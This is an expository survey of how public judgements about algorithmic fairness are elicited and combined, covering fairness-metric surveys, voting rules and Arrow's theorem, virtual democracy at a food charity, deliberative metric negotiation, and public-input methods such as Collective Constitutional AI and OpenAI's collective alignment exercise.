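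There is little evidence on how having a personal stake affects people's choices. Srivastava and colleagues note that the online workers in their study had nothing to gain or lose. The credit study used potential loan applicants but did not tell them how the model would rate them, because earlier research had found that people consider a system fairer when it favours them. Parents and social workers gave similar answers about child welfare, but there were four parents, so only a very large difference would have been noticeable. None of these studies asked people who were waiting for a real decision.

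*Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,000 people in four countries and found that nationality made the largest difference to which fairness metric they chose. Respondents in France most often chose equal numbers from each group, those in Japan and the United States chose equal opportunity, and those in China leaned towards equalized odds. Men were slightly more likely than women to choose demographic parity. The researchers suggest that French respondents may be used to policies of balanced representation, or may have picked the easiest rule or answered at random.

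Poor comprehension makes the last explanation plausible. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 respondents got at least half of the eight test questions right, including 241 of the 1,000 in France, and the researchers based their analysis on those 1,533. The English questionnaire they published also describes "equal ratio", their name for demographic parity, in the same words as "equal number". If respondents read that text, it would have caused some of the wrong answers.

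### From answers to limits

Some of these judgements look stable. In the child welfare interviews, participants gave the same answer about a criterion for 88% of the attributes on average. Americans of different ages, races and parties were willing to trade some efficiency for equity. People's choice of metric is much less stable. In Sasaki and colleagues' survey, about half of the respondents switched metrics between hiring and an employee award, although both scenarios concerned men, women and sales. No participants in these studies were asked the same question about their preferences again weeks later, so we don't know how many would repeat their answers.

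An exact limit such as 3.2% is therefore too fragile to build directly into a model. It may also be too precise to check. In a group of only 20 applicants, one changed decision moves the approval rate by five percentage points.

One model can often meet several strict limits that were set separately, but sometimes only a useless model can meet them all. A bank that rated everybody a good risk would perfectly satisfy seven of the eight standard metrics in the credit study. It would fail the eighth, predictive parity, whenever the groups repaid at different rates. For most combinations, the important question is how much the limits would reduce accuracy, and participants had no information about that.

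Adding predictive parity makes the conflict much harder to avoid. Suppose residents asked the welfare office to keep the differences between groups a and b within five percentage points for false positive rates, true positive rates and positive predictive values. With base rates of 50% and 20%, and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, the identity behind Chouldechova's proof implies that the office could meet these modest-sounding limits only if it wrongly flagged at most about 8% of correct applications in group a and 3% in group b. The current model wrongly flags 20% and 5%, so the office would need a much better model or would have to miss many more errors.

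Luo and colleagues did not train a model under anybody's limits, so their participants never faced this problem. Before adopting any limit, an office could train such models and show each resident the most accurate one that met her requests, with the number of honest people investigated and errors missed. She could then revise her requests. Ten of the 26 participants in the credit study changed their priorities without seeing such numbers, and more might have done so if they had seen them.

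## How can conflicting judgements be combined into one rule?

Even residents who have seen the drawbacks of each limit will ask for different limits, and the welfare office can enforce only one. It needs a method of aggregation, a stated rule that combines many people's judgements into one collective choice.

### Seven people and four answers

Suppose the office asks seven people for the largest gap in false positive rates between groups a and b they would accept. Three applicants answer 0, 0 and 2 percentage points, two caseworkers answer 5 and 10, and two taxpayers both answer 15. The gap is 15 points today, so the taxpayers want no change. Then eight more taxpayers join and also answer 15.

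| Rule | Seven people | Fifteen people |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all answers | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Median (the middle answer) | 5 | 15 |
| Average of the three groups' averages | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Midpoint between the lowest and highest answers | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the office meets the cap by raising group a's threshold alone, it can wrongly investigate at most 50 of that group's 500 honest applicants under a cap of 5 points, and at most 100 under a cap of 15 points. Adding the eight taxpayers therefore doubles this maximum when the median sets the cap.

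The mean and the median both count every person equally, so the result depends on who takes part. An extreme answer can move the mean much more than the median. If one of the original taxpayers had said 50 instead of 15, the mean would have risen from 6.7 to 11.7, but the median would have stayed at 5. If everybody prefers caps closer to their own answer, the median would beat any other cap in a majority vote, and nobody could gain by exaggerating when the median is used.

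Averaging the groups' averages gives each group the same influence, whatever its size. Among the fifteen people, one applicant counts as much as three taxpayers. But someone has to decide how to divide people into groups, and if the office treated the applicant who said 2 as a separate group, the result would fall from 7.7 to 6.1.

The midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest answers. It keeps the largest concession as small as possible, so nobody ends up more than 7.5 points from their own answer. This resembles full acceptability, under which the best option is the one most acceptable to the people who like it least. However, with a concession of 7.5 points, an applicant might lose her home while a taxpayer might lose a few cents. The midpoint is also easy to manipulate, because a single answer of 50 would raise it to 25.

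Whether ten taxpayers should count as ten people or as one interest is a political question, so arithmetic can't determine which rule is right. The all-affected principle, which Wong relies on, doesn't resolve the question either.

### Trade-offs that have to fit together

An office often needs several numbers to compare harms, such as wrongful investigations with missed errors, missed errors with weeks of delay, and wrongful investigations with weeks of delay. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015) proposed settling such comparisons by vote. Their examples are environmental, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using a gallon of gasoline. For a single comparison, they favour the median answer because it limits each voter's influence and rewards honest answers.

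Several medians can contradict one another, as three voters in their example show:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An acre of cleared forest, in gallons of gasoline | 100 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| A gallon of gasoline, in bags of trash | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| An acre of cleared forest, in bags of trash | 200 | 300 | 600 | 300 |

Each voter's judgements are consistent. Voter 1, for example, equates an acre with 100 gallons and a gallon with two bags, and therefore an acre with 200 bags. The medians are inconsistent, because they equate an acre with 200 gallons and a gallon with two bags, which implies 400 bags per acre, but the median for acres and bags is 300. A policymaker who used the medians would value forest differently depending on whether the calculation went through gasoline.

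*Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) requires society's numbers to be consistent and as close as possible to what people said. The simplest method is to choose the consistent set of numbers with the smallest total difference from the voters' numbers. In the example, this changes the value of a gallon from 2 bags to 1.5 and leaves the other medians alone. But if the voters had expressed the same opinions using units of forest 10,000 times smaller, the method would have kept the 2 and changed a different number.

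The researchers therefore compare logarithms. Let t_ab be the number of units of b that society considers as bad as one unit of a, and let t_ab(i) be voter i's answer. The rule is:

minimise Σ |log t_ab − log t_ab(i)|, summed over all voters and all pairs

subject to t_ab × t_bc = t_ac

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so doubling a voter's number counts as much as halving it, and the choice of units no longer matters. Conitzer and colleagues proved that, among rules that minimise a total distance of this sort, only this one always picks the median for a single comparison and gives every disagreement the same weight whatever the units. Logarithms also turn the consistency requirement into simple addition, so a computer can find the result quickly. In *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019) made the calculation even faster by showing that it is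 closely related to a standard network flow problem.

The rule does not always give a single answer. For the three voters above, it would be equally good to lower 200 gallons to 150, lower 2 bags to 1.5 or raise 300 bags to 400, so somebody would have to break the tie.

Whoever writes the questionnaire can also influence the result by how they divide up a question, even if nobody's views change. An example from the 2015 proposal can be adapted to the welfare office. Suppose a wrongful investigation causes delay and stress, and three residents compare each harm with missed errors. One thinks the delay is as bad as two missed errors and the stress as bad as one. Another thinks the reverse, and the third thinks each harm is as bad as one missed error. The median is one for each harm, so adding the medians makes a wrongful investigation as bad as two missed errors. But if the office asked about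 the investigation as a whole, two of the three residents would say it was as bad as three missed errors, and the median would be three.

### Arrow's theorem

People who cannot put a number on a trade-off may still be able to rank the options. Suppose an applicant ranks equal false positive rates first, predictive parity second and demographic parity last. A caseworker ranks predictive parity first, demographic parity second and equal false positive rates last. A taxpayer ranks demographic parity first, equal false positive rates second and predictive parity last. Two of the three prefer equal false positive rates to predictive parity, two prefer predictive parity to demographic parity, and two prefer demographic parity to equal false positive rates, so majority voting produces a cycle.

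The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty is general. When there are three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
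- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Most practical voting rules break the condition about pairs. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose three residents rank equal false positive rates first, predictive parity second and demographic parity last, while two others swap the top two. Equal false positive rates win by 8 points to 7. If those two residents move demographic parity up to second place, perhaps deliberately to change the result, predictive parity wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their view of which of the two leading options is better.

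The theorem applies only to rankings of three or more options, and only if people may hold any ranking. Majority rule works well for two options. It also works if the options lie on a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal, which is why the median cap avoids the problem. The theorem also does not cover rules that use numbers with a shared meaning, such as percentage points. Zhang and colleagues remark that, unusually for this field, the conditions on trade-offs lead to a single rule instead of an impossibility.

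### Letting models vote

A welfare office might set its cap once every few years, but some organisations face a new choice many times a day and cannot hold a vote each time. One proposed solution is virtual democracy, in which researchers ask people about sample cases, train a model of each person's preferences, and use the models to predict how each person would vote on new cases. The predicted votes are then combined into a decision.

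*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) presented an early version of this approach. It used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people who visited the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Running a separate model of each person's preferences would take too long in an emergency, so the researchers merged the models into one.

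Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that this merging favours the majority. Each person's model is a list of weights on features such as the age of the people in danger, and the merged model uses the average weights. They studied a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group holding the same views. By their formula, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more. A minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of disputed cases if the groups agree on half of all comparisons, but in only about 13% if they agree on one in six.

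Strategic answers make this worse because the majority can report exaggerated weights that cancel out the minority's. Whenever the two groups settle on stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute. Choosing one person's model at random for each decision would give the minority its proportional share and remove any reason to lie, but it would leave the treatment of each case to chance.

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, keep the models separate and let each one rank the options. To account for the models' mistakes, they assume that the probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order and φ lies between zero and one. A smaller φ means a more accurate model. They then ask which voting rules would usually give the same result with the predicted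 rankings as with the true ones.

They proved that the Borda count does so when the options' true scores are far enough apart. The probability that errors reverse the order of two such options shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that rules based on majority comparisons between pairs can fail even when the true majorities are large.

An example with 100 voters and 40 food pantries shows why. Suppose 55 voters rank pantry A first and pantry B second, while 45 rank B first and A last. If the models order neighbouring options correctly 80% of the time, about 11 of the 55 models will put B ahead of A. Almost none of the other 45 models will make the opposite mistake, because those voters rank A and B so far apart. A true majority of 55 to 45 for A becomes a predicted majority of 56 to 44 for B. The Borda count puts B far ahead with both the true and the predicted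 rankings, since A gets no points from 45 voters.

So the Borda count is robust here, but a supporter of majority rule would say that it picks the wrong pantry. Another standard is the total benefit to the voters. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives the same upper bound on the welfare that voters can lose under the Borda count and under Copeland's method, which ranks options by their majority wins. That bound is therefore no reason to prefer either one. The best argument for the Borda count in virtual democracy is the practical one that it tolerates learning errors and is easy to explain.

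### A food charity's algorithm

The fullest test of virtual democracy took place at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, one dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to send more food to places in greater need, but this could mean longer drives for volunteers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved build an algorithm to make this trade-off, and reported the work in *WeBuildAI* (2019).

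#### Who took part

The researchers built models for three members of the charity's staff, eight representatives of recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. One of the volunteers' models came from a couple who took part together. Apart from the staff, participants had replied to an email from the charity. All but one were white. Fifteen completed every individual session. The researchers paid participants $10 an hour.

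The clients who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought these clients knew too little about how deliveries worked, so staff at food pantries and shelters spoke for them. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this gap and planned to include clients later.

#### How they built their models

The researchers chose eight factors that people in earlier interviews had considered relevant, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation. Participants first picked one recipient from each of 40 to 50 invented pairs, and the researchers trained a model on their choices. In another session, participants wrote an explicit rule by giving points to each factor. Many then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the model.

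Finally, participants saw graphs of both models and the cases where the two disagreed. Ten of the 15 chose the trained model, and five chose their own rule. One of the five chose his rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the trained model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case reactions.

What people said they wanted depended partly on how they were asked. One staff member's written rule favoured poor areas, but she gave more weight to travel time when making comparisons because they reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model based on her comparisons and described the one based on her written rule as idealistic.

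#### How much each vote counted

All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. Lee and colleagues averaged the weights they proposed:

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

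Participants gave staff the most weight because staff run the service and know it best. Participants, including most donors, gave donors the least because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building. One employee therefore had as much influence as five recipient organisations. With equal votes, the staff's share would have been 13%.

Letting participants set the weights seems fairer than leaving this to the researchers, but someone still has to decide whose proposals count and how to combine them. The researchers took a simple average of the weights proposed by people whom they and the charity had recruited. Clients might have proposed very different weights.

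For each donation, every model ranks the eligible organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top twelve, with each organisation's score and its average rank among staff, recipients, volunteers and donors, and makes the final choice.

#### What changed

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity handled over five months in 2018. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices and with random allocation. The Gini index in the table is zero if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

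| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to a single organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

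The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, and the typical trip became slightly shorter. This suggests the dispatchers had not faced a strict trade-off between need and distance. Part of the old inequality arose because they tended to remember organisations they had recently chosen.

The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from participation. Random allocation distributed donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, though it did not favour poorer areas. The researchers did not test an algorithm designed by experts alone, or one with equal votes. A simple formula combining distance, poverty and time since the last donation might have done just as well. The results also come from a simulation, and dispatchers who can choose from twelve suggestions might return to their old habits.

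Participation also had effects that a formula would not have produced. Staff discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave need as much weight. Participants generally considered the algorithm fair and trusted the charity more. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her.

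Lee and colleagues think participants could hardly benefit from giving false answers, because each model affects many decisions that nobody can foresee. This is plausible for a volunteer who wants to influence one delivery, but less so for a large food pantry, which could expect to gain from any model that favours large organisations.

### Sharing decisions over time

A Borda vote on each donation could still favour one side overall if the same people won every time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules that share out a series of decisions among voters. If 51% of voters always agree, ordinary majority voting gives them every decision. Under a proportional rule, a group that makes up 30% of voters and always agrees should approve of at least 30% of the decisions.

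One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, treats each decision as a load of one unit, split among the voters who support it. It chooses the option that keeps the largest total load on any voter as low as possible. Suppose seven voters always want A and three always want B. A wins the first two decisions, which leaves each of its supporters with a load of 2/7. A third win would raise that to 3/7, while a win for B would give each of its supporters only 1/3, so B wins the third decision. After ten decisions, A has won seven and B three. The rule works without a predefined list of groups or knowledge of future decisions.

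Chandak and colleagues also tried proportional rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained one model for each country and let the countries' models vote on new dilemmas. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers, unless the voters already had very similar preferences.

Recommender systems, which choose the films, products or loans that a website shows each user, also make many small decisions in a row. Robin Burke and colleagues propose treating each fairness concern as a separate software agent. On a site that recommends small loans to lenders, one agent might track whether borrowers in every region get enough exposure, and another might track whether both large and small loans do. An allocation rule decides which agents take part in the next recommendation, based partly on the system's recent performance on each concern,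 so a neglected concern can gain influence until that performance improves. A voting rule then combines the agents' rankings with a ranking based on the user's own tastes.

These agents compete on behalf of concerns rather than people, so borrowers have no say unless somebody asks them which concerns should have an agent and how to measure each one. Taking turns also suits some decisions better than others. A food pantry that misses one delivery can receive the next, but an applicant who is wrongly investigated gains nothing if the office uses a different constraint the following month.

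### The objection that aggregation is not democracy

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling work of this kind, such as WeBuildAI, democratic. They draw on three theories to argue that democracy is more than finding the policy that most people prefer. For Joseph Schumpeter, voters choose leaders, who then have to govern and make strategic decisions. For Robert Dahl, organisations compete to represent different parts of the public. For Jürgen Habermas, citizens exchange arguments that may change their minds. An algorithm that collects fixed preferences and adds them up leaves all of this out.

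They also fear that if people come to think of democracy as a calculation, governments may find it easier to replace public involvement with technical systems, and the companies that control the data and computing power would gain influence.

Lee and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their participants could reconsider their preferences while taking part. One volunteer realised while writing her rule that she had been favouring large organisations in some cases and small ones in others, and decided that size should not matter. Participants also saw the other groups' average models, and a human dispatcher still made the final decision. The researchers suggest that public discussion may be necessary where opinions are polarised.

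The designers could add that the alternative at 412 Food Rescue was a few dispatchers working from memory, or a programmer choosing the weights, rather than a parliament. The algorithm gave volunteers and food pantries more influence over where the food went than either alternative. This reply works best if the designers claim only to have improved how one organisation collects democratic input, not to have reproduced democracy.

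The procedure does not address the point about argument, because participants formed their views mostly in individual sessions with a researcher. Only five of them attended the one-hour workshop where they discussed one another's models and how much each group's vote should count. A volunteer who cared about poverty could see that the staff disagreed with her, but she had little chance to persuade them.

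## What does deliberation add to a vote?

That volunteer would have had a better chance of persuading the staff through deliberation, a structured discussion in which participants exchange reasons and may change their minds before a decision. Suppose the welfare office brings applicants, caseworkers and taxpayers together. An applicant could explain that an investigation delayed her payments for two months, which the others may not have known was possible. A taxpayer who wanted more checks would have to give a reason, and the others could test it. Somebody might also suggest an option that was not on the ballot, such as phoning applicants about a missing document before opening an investigation.

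People also agree when they are tired or outranked, so agreement at the end of a meeting does not prove that any of this happened. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes more useful questions, including whether participants justify their claims, whether individual and collective positions change, and whether participants accept the remaining disagreements as legitimate.

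Deliberation usually comes before a vote and does not replace it. Members of a citizens' assembly hear and question information, then debate it. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), assemblies often forward only recommendations that more than 75% of members support, and these do not always bind policymakers. A recommendation also tends to be a sentence, so somebody has to translate it into the metric, list of groups and cap that a welfare model needs.

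### Negotiating a metric

*EARN Fairness* avoids much of the translation by having people negotiate over the metrics themselves. The name stands for the four steps of the procedure:

1. Explain. In an individual session, each participant uses an interactive tool that applies eight fairness metrics to a credit-rating model and shows which applicants are behind each result.
2. Ask. The participant ranks three preferred metrics, sets the largest violation they would accept and gives reasons.
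3. Review. Participants meet as a team and go through the definitions again.
4. Negotiate. The team chooses or defines a metric that every member can accept.

The researchers tried this with 18 people who had no background in AI and whom a lender might one day assess. They split the participants into three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences so that each team would have something to negotiate. One person missed the team session. The researchers did not intervene in the discussions, but they had a Borda vote ready in case a team could not agree.

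All three teams reached agreement without it, and each combined conditional statistical parity (equal approval rates among comparable applicants) with counterfactual fairness (the same rating if only a protected attribute changes).

The first team narrowed its options mostly by majority vote, until two metrics remained, each with three supporters. One member objected that group metrics could favour one of two applicants with the same income and credit score because of their group. Another thought that looking only at individuals would be selfish. The team settled on conditional statistical parity as the general rule, with counterfactual fairness as a second test when somebody complained. By then, two members had already given up their first choices. One had originally ranked equal opportunity first, and the other had not put either finalist in their top three.

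In the second team, members took turns defending their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. The team ended the deadlock by adding metrics, first conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness, and then consistency (similar people get similar ratings), which one member wanted to include. The member who had ranked equalized odds first had to settle for their second choice, conditional statistical parity. That member had earlier doubted that counterfactual fairness would make much difference.

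The third team held a debate, which a few members dominated. Three people favoured counterfactual fairness and two favoured conditional statistical parity. The larger side won, so the team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second. The absent member had ranked conditional statistical parity first, so full attendance might have produced another even split.

Adding up individual rankings would have produced part of this result. When the researchers gave three points to each person's first choice, two to the second and one to the third, conditional statistical parity won with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Discussion added the combinations, and the first team's was a new option because no metric on the list included a second look after a complaint. There is less evidence that discussion changed people's preferences.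 One member of the first team worked out an objection to consistency that had been unclear to them in the individual session, but the researchers recorded only what each team agreed on, not whether individuals would now rank the metrics differently.

It is easy to agree by adding metrics when nobody can see the trade-offs. The teams did not find out whether a model could satisfy all their chosen metrics at once, or how accurate it would be. They also agreed on metrics but not on how large a gap between groups to allow, so a developer who adopted a team's decision would still have to choose the limit. In the individual sessions, the gap people would accept had ranged from 0% to 30%.

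### Building a model in order to discuss it

In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023) had people build models and look at the results. They worked with a master's programme at a US public university, where faculty committees decide whom to admit. Nine students and seven faculty members took part in four online sessions of up to two and a half hours. The researchers kept students and faculty apart because some students might take a course taught by one of the faculty participants.

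Participants first examined data on 2,207 past applicants and a model that predicted the committees' decisions from 18 variables, such as grades, test scores and work experience. Each person then chose which variables a model should use and wrote down why. The group discussed these choices and decided on each variable by majority vote, with the facilitator breaking ties to save time. The researchers trained one model for the group and one for each participant, and everybody compared the models' weights, their errors and their decisions on anonymous applicants.

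Participants drew many of their reasons from personal experience. One student wanted to leave out the GRE, a standardised test, because she had not needed it when she applied. Another wanted to keep it because she had worked several jobs during college, and a good score could show that she was more able than her grades suggested. All but one participant included whether an applicant was the first in the family to attend college, although several called it a poor substitute for social class.

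Some people changed their minds, but often because of the model rather than another person's argument. One student valued awards in principle but found them irrelevant once she looked at individual applicants. Another had left out first-generation status, but after seeing that the group's model did not penalise first-generation students, she decided she would have included it. Discussion seems to have mattered more when one student asked for adjustable weights and another came to agree while thinking aloud about applicants who had taken harder courses.

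The most important disagreement was about false positives, meaning applicants whom the model accepted but the past committee had rejected. Nearly all the students preferred a model with many false positives, because it gave people a chance and might correct old biases. Faculty preferred one with few, and one faculty member argued that admitting somebody who could not succeed would do more harm. Deliberation is supposed to address this kind of conflict, but the two groups never met. Zhang and colleagues suggest public discussions between them, or a weighted vote like the one at the food charity, as possible next steps.

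Separating students from faculty did not remove all differences in power. One faculty member told the researchers afterwards that a colleague's defence of the GRE had hurt her so much that she looked away from the screen. She also mentioned differences in seniority among the people in the session. She thought requiring the test was unfair to Indigenous applicants in remote areas, who have little access to preparation, but her colleagues could have assessed that reason only if she had felt able to give it.

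The sessions produced proposals about how to design and use a system. Participants wanted to record disability and veteran status, measure social class better and offer more than two options for gender. Everybody opposed fully automated admissions. Students proposed using a model to alert reviewers to their own biases, faculty wanted summaries that would save time, and both groups suggested recruiting more widely. No one proposed a limit on a fairness metric. The tool had a page on equal opportunity and demographic parity, but participants found it so hard to discuss that the facilitators turned the conversation to applicants' attributes instead.

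### From public statements to written principles

The public can influence language models in a different way, because developers can train them on instructions written in ordinary language. In a method called Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, known as a constitution. The model revises its own answers to better follow the principles, and the developer trains it on the revisions. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developer uses those choices as feedback for further training.

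In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to supply principles for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collaborated on the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not necessarily by race, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements on the online platform Polis and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

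The researchers removed statements that were duplicated, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. They also left out requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity. They then used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups and scored each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = Pr(agree | group A) × Pr(agree | group B)

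A statement supported by 95% of one group and 50% of the other scores only 0.48, even if the first group is large enough to give it a comfortable majority overall. The researchers accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a list of similar length. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have narrowly missed it.

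*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority if the software identifies it as an opinion group, but it offers little protection to people spread across both groups. If 5% of each group opposed a statement because it would harm people with a rare disability, and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily.

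Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They measured social bias with a benchmark of questions that do not contain enough information for an answer, checking whether the models relied on stereotypes. The model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions, and the difference was particularly large for disability. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics. The public model also declined more often to give political opinions, so it may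 have scored better on bias partly because it was more reluctant to guess. The researchers compared only one model of each kind, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

Participants in Huang and colleagues' experiment read one another's statements but could not question or answer them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that tools built on separate statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's views, and Huang and colleagues recommend adding discussion between participants. Their experiment therefore tests whether a developer can train a model on public input, but provides little evidence about the effect of deliberation.

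### Why a principle is not a constraint

Suppose the residents consulted by the welfare office unanimously adopt the principle "Treat honest applicants equally, whatever group they belong to." Most people would take this to mean equal false positive rates, but it does not specify which groups to compare, whether a gap of five percentage points is acceptable, or what to do if equality means missing more errors. A principle such as "Be fair to every group" would not settle the choice between equal false positive rates and predictive parity. Broad wording makes agreement easier, which may partly explain the high consensus Huang and colleagues found. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

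Training also uses instructions and constraints differently. An instruction to choose the most respectful response ranks two answers but sets no minimum, so both could be disrespectful. A constraint sets a limit that a model either stays within or exceeds. The limit applies to many decisions together, since a gap between two groups' false positive rates can't be found by looking at one applicant. Nor can it be found by using a feedback model to compare two answers to a single question.

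Conflicts between principles are also easier to overlook than conflicts between constraints. An office that imposes incompatible constraints will find that no useful model satisfies them all, but a constitution can contain incompatible principles while the model favours one in some answers and another in others. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model and had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow any particular principle.

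Principles can guide a chatbot through situations that nobody foresaw, and people without technical training can read and dispute them. But for a system that makes one kind of decision thousands of times, these advantages matter less than knowing how often it wrongly flags each group.

### Later exercises

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Because the Model Spec does not rank answers, OpenAI had a language model interpret the document and rank them accordingly. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism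 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a language model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent; the automated method had missed this. Staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that the update changed the guidelines on political content.

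Participants worked alone and did not have to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI focused on preferences that most of them shared and left their disagreements for future research, although deliberation would be most useful where participants disagree.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such disagreements in the constitution of a publicly developed national language model, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would mark each one as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would include the minority's version alongside the main one. The same committee would draft both, because a separate drafter might weaken the minority's version by writing it badly. If one group's view kept ending up as the minority version, readers could see the pattern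 in the record.

This could work for a chatbot, which can present both views or refer the question to a person. A welfare office could publish a minority's reasons for a cap of zero, but if it had adopted a cap of five points, it would still use a model with that cap to select people to investigate.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the plan only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. When developers held half of the seats, the process withstood attempts by up to 55% of citizens to insert harmful provisions. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, it collapsed once at least three quarters of citizens had bad intentions. Because the simulation assumed that all developers were honest, it could not test the risk that developers ignore what citizens say. Beltoft and colleagues call this "participation washing" and consider it hard to prevent by design.

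### Who translates, and who can check

The power of developers matters because they, or researchers working with them, usually turn the public's words into a specification.

| | What participants produced | Who translated it | Could participants check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EARN Fairness* | An ordered combination of metrics | Nobody, since no new model followed | They could see each metric's result on the existing model, but not the effect of their decision |
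| Zhang and colleagues | A list of variables | The researchers, who chose the type of model and trained it | Yes, in the same session |
| Huang and colleagues | Statements and votes | The researchers, who selected, merged and reworded the statements | The process had no step for this |
| OpenAI | Rankings and written reasons | A researcher or a language model, followed by internal reviewers | No |

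Some of these translators took precautions. Huang and colleagues had two or three people make each set of edits independently and then resolve their differences. They also published the data and code, so outsiders can trace how statements became principles. OpenAI published its data too, and acknowledged that its proposals might not match what participants meant and that it could be sure only by asking them about each change and its effects.

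In *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), citizens' panels in the UK discussed how far the country should reduce its energy use in different sectors. Researchers turned the discussions into numbers for their models, and most of the panels met again to review the results alongside the discussions behind them. The researchers then combined the sectors in a model of the whole energy system, and a panel considered the overall trade-offs before a final scenario was drawn up.

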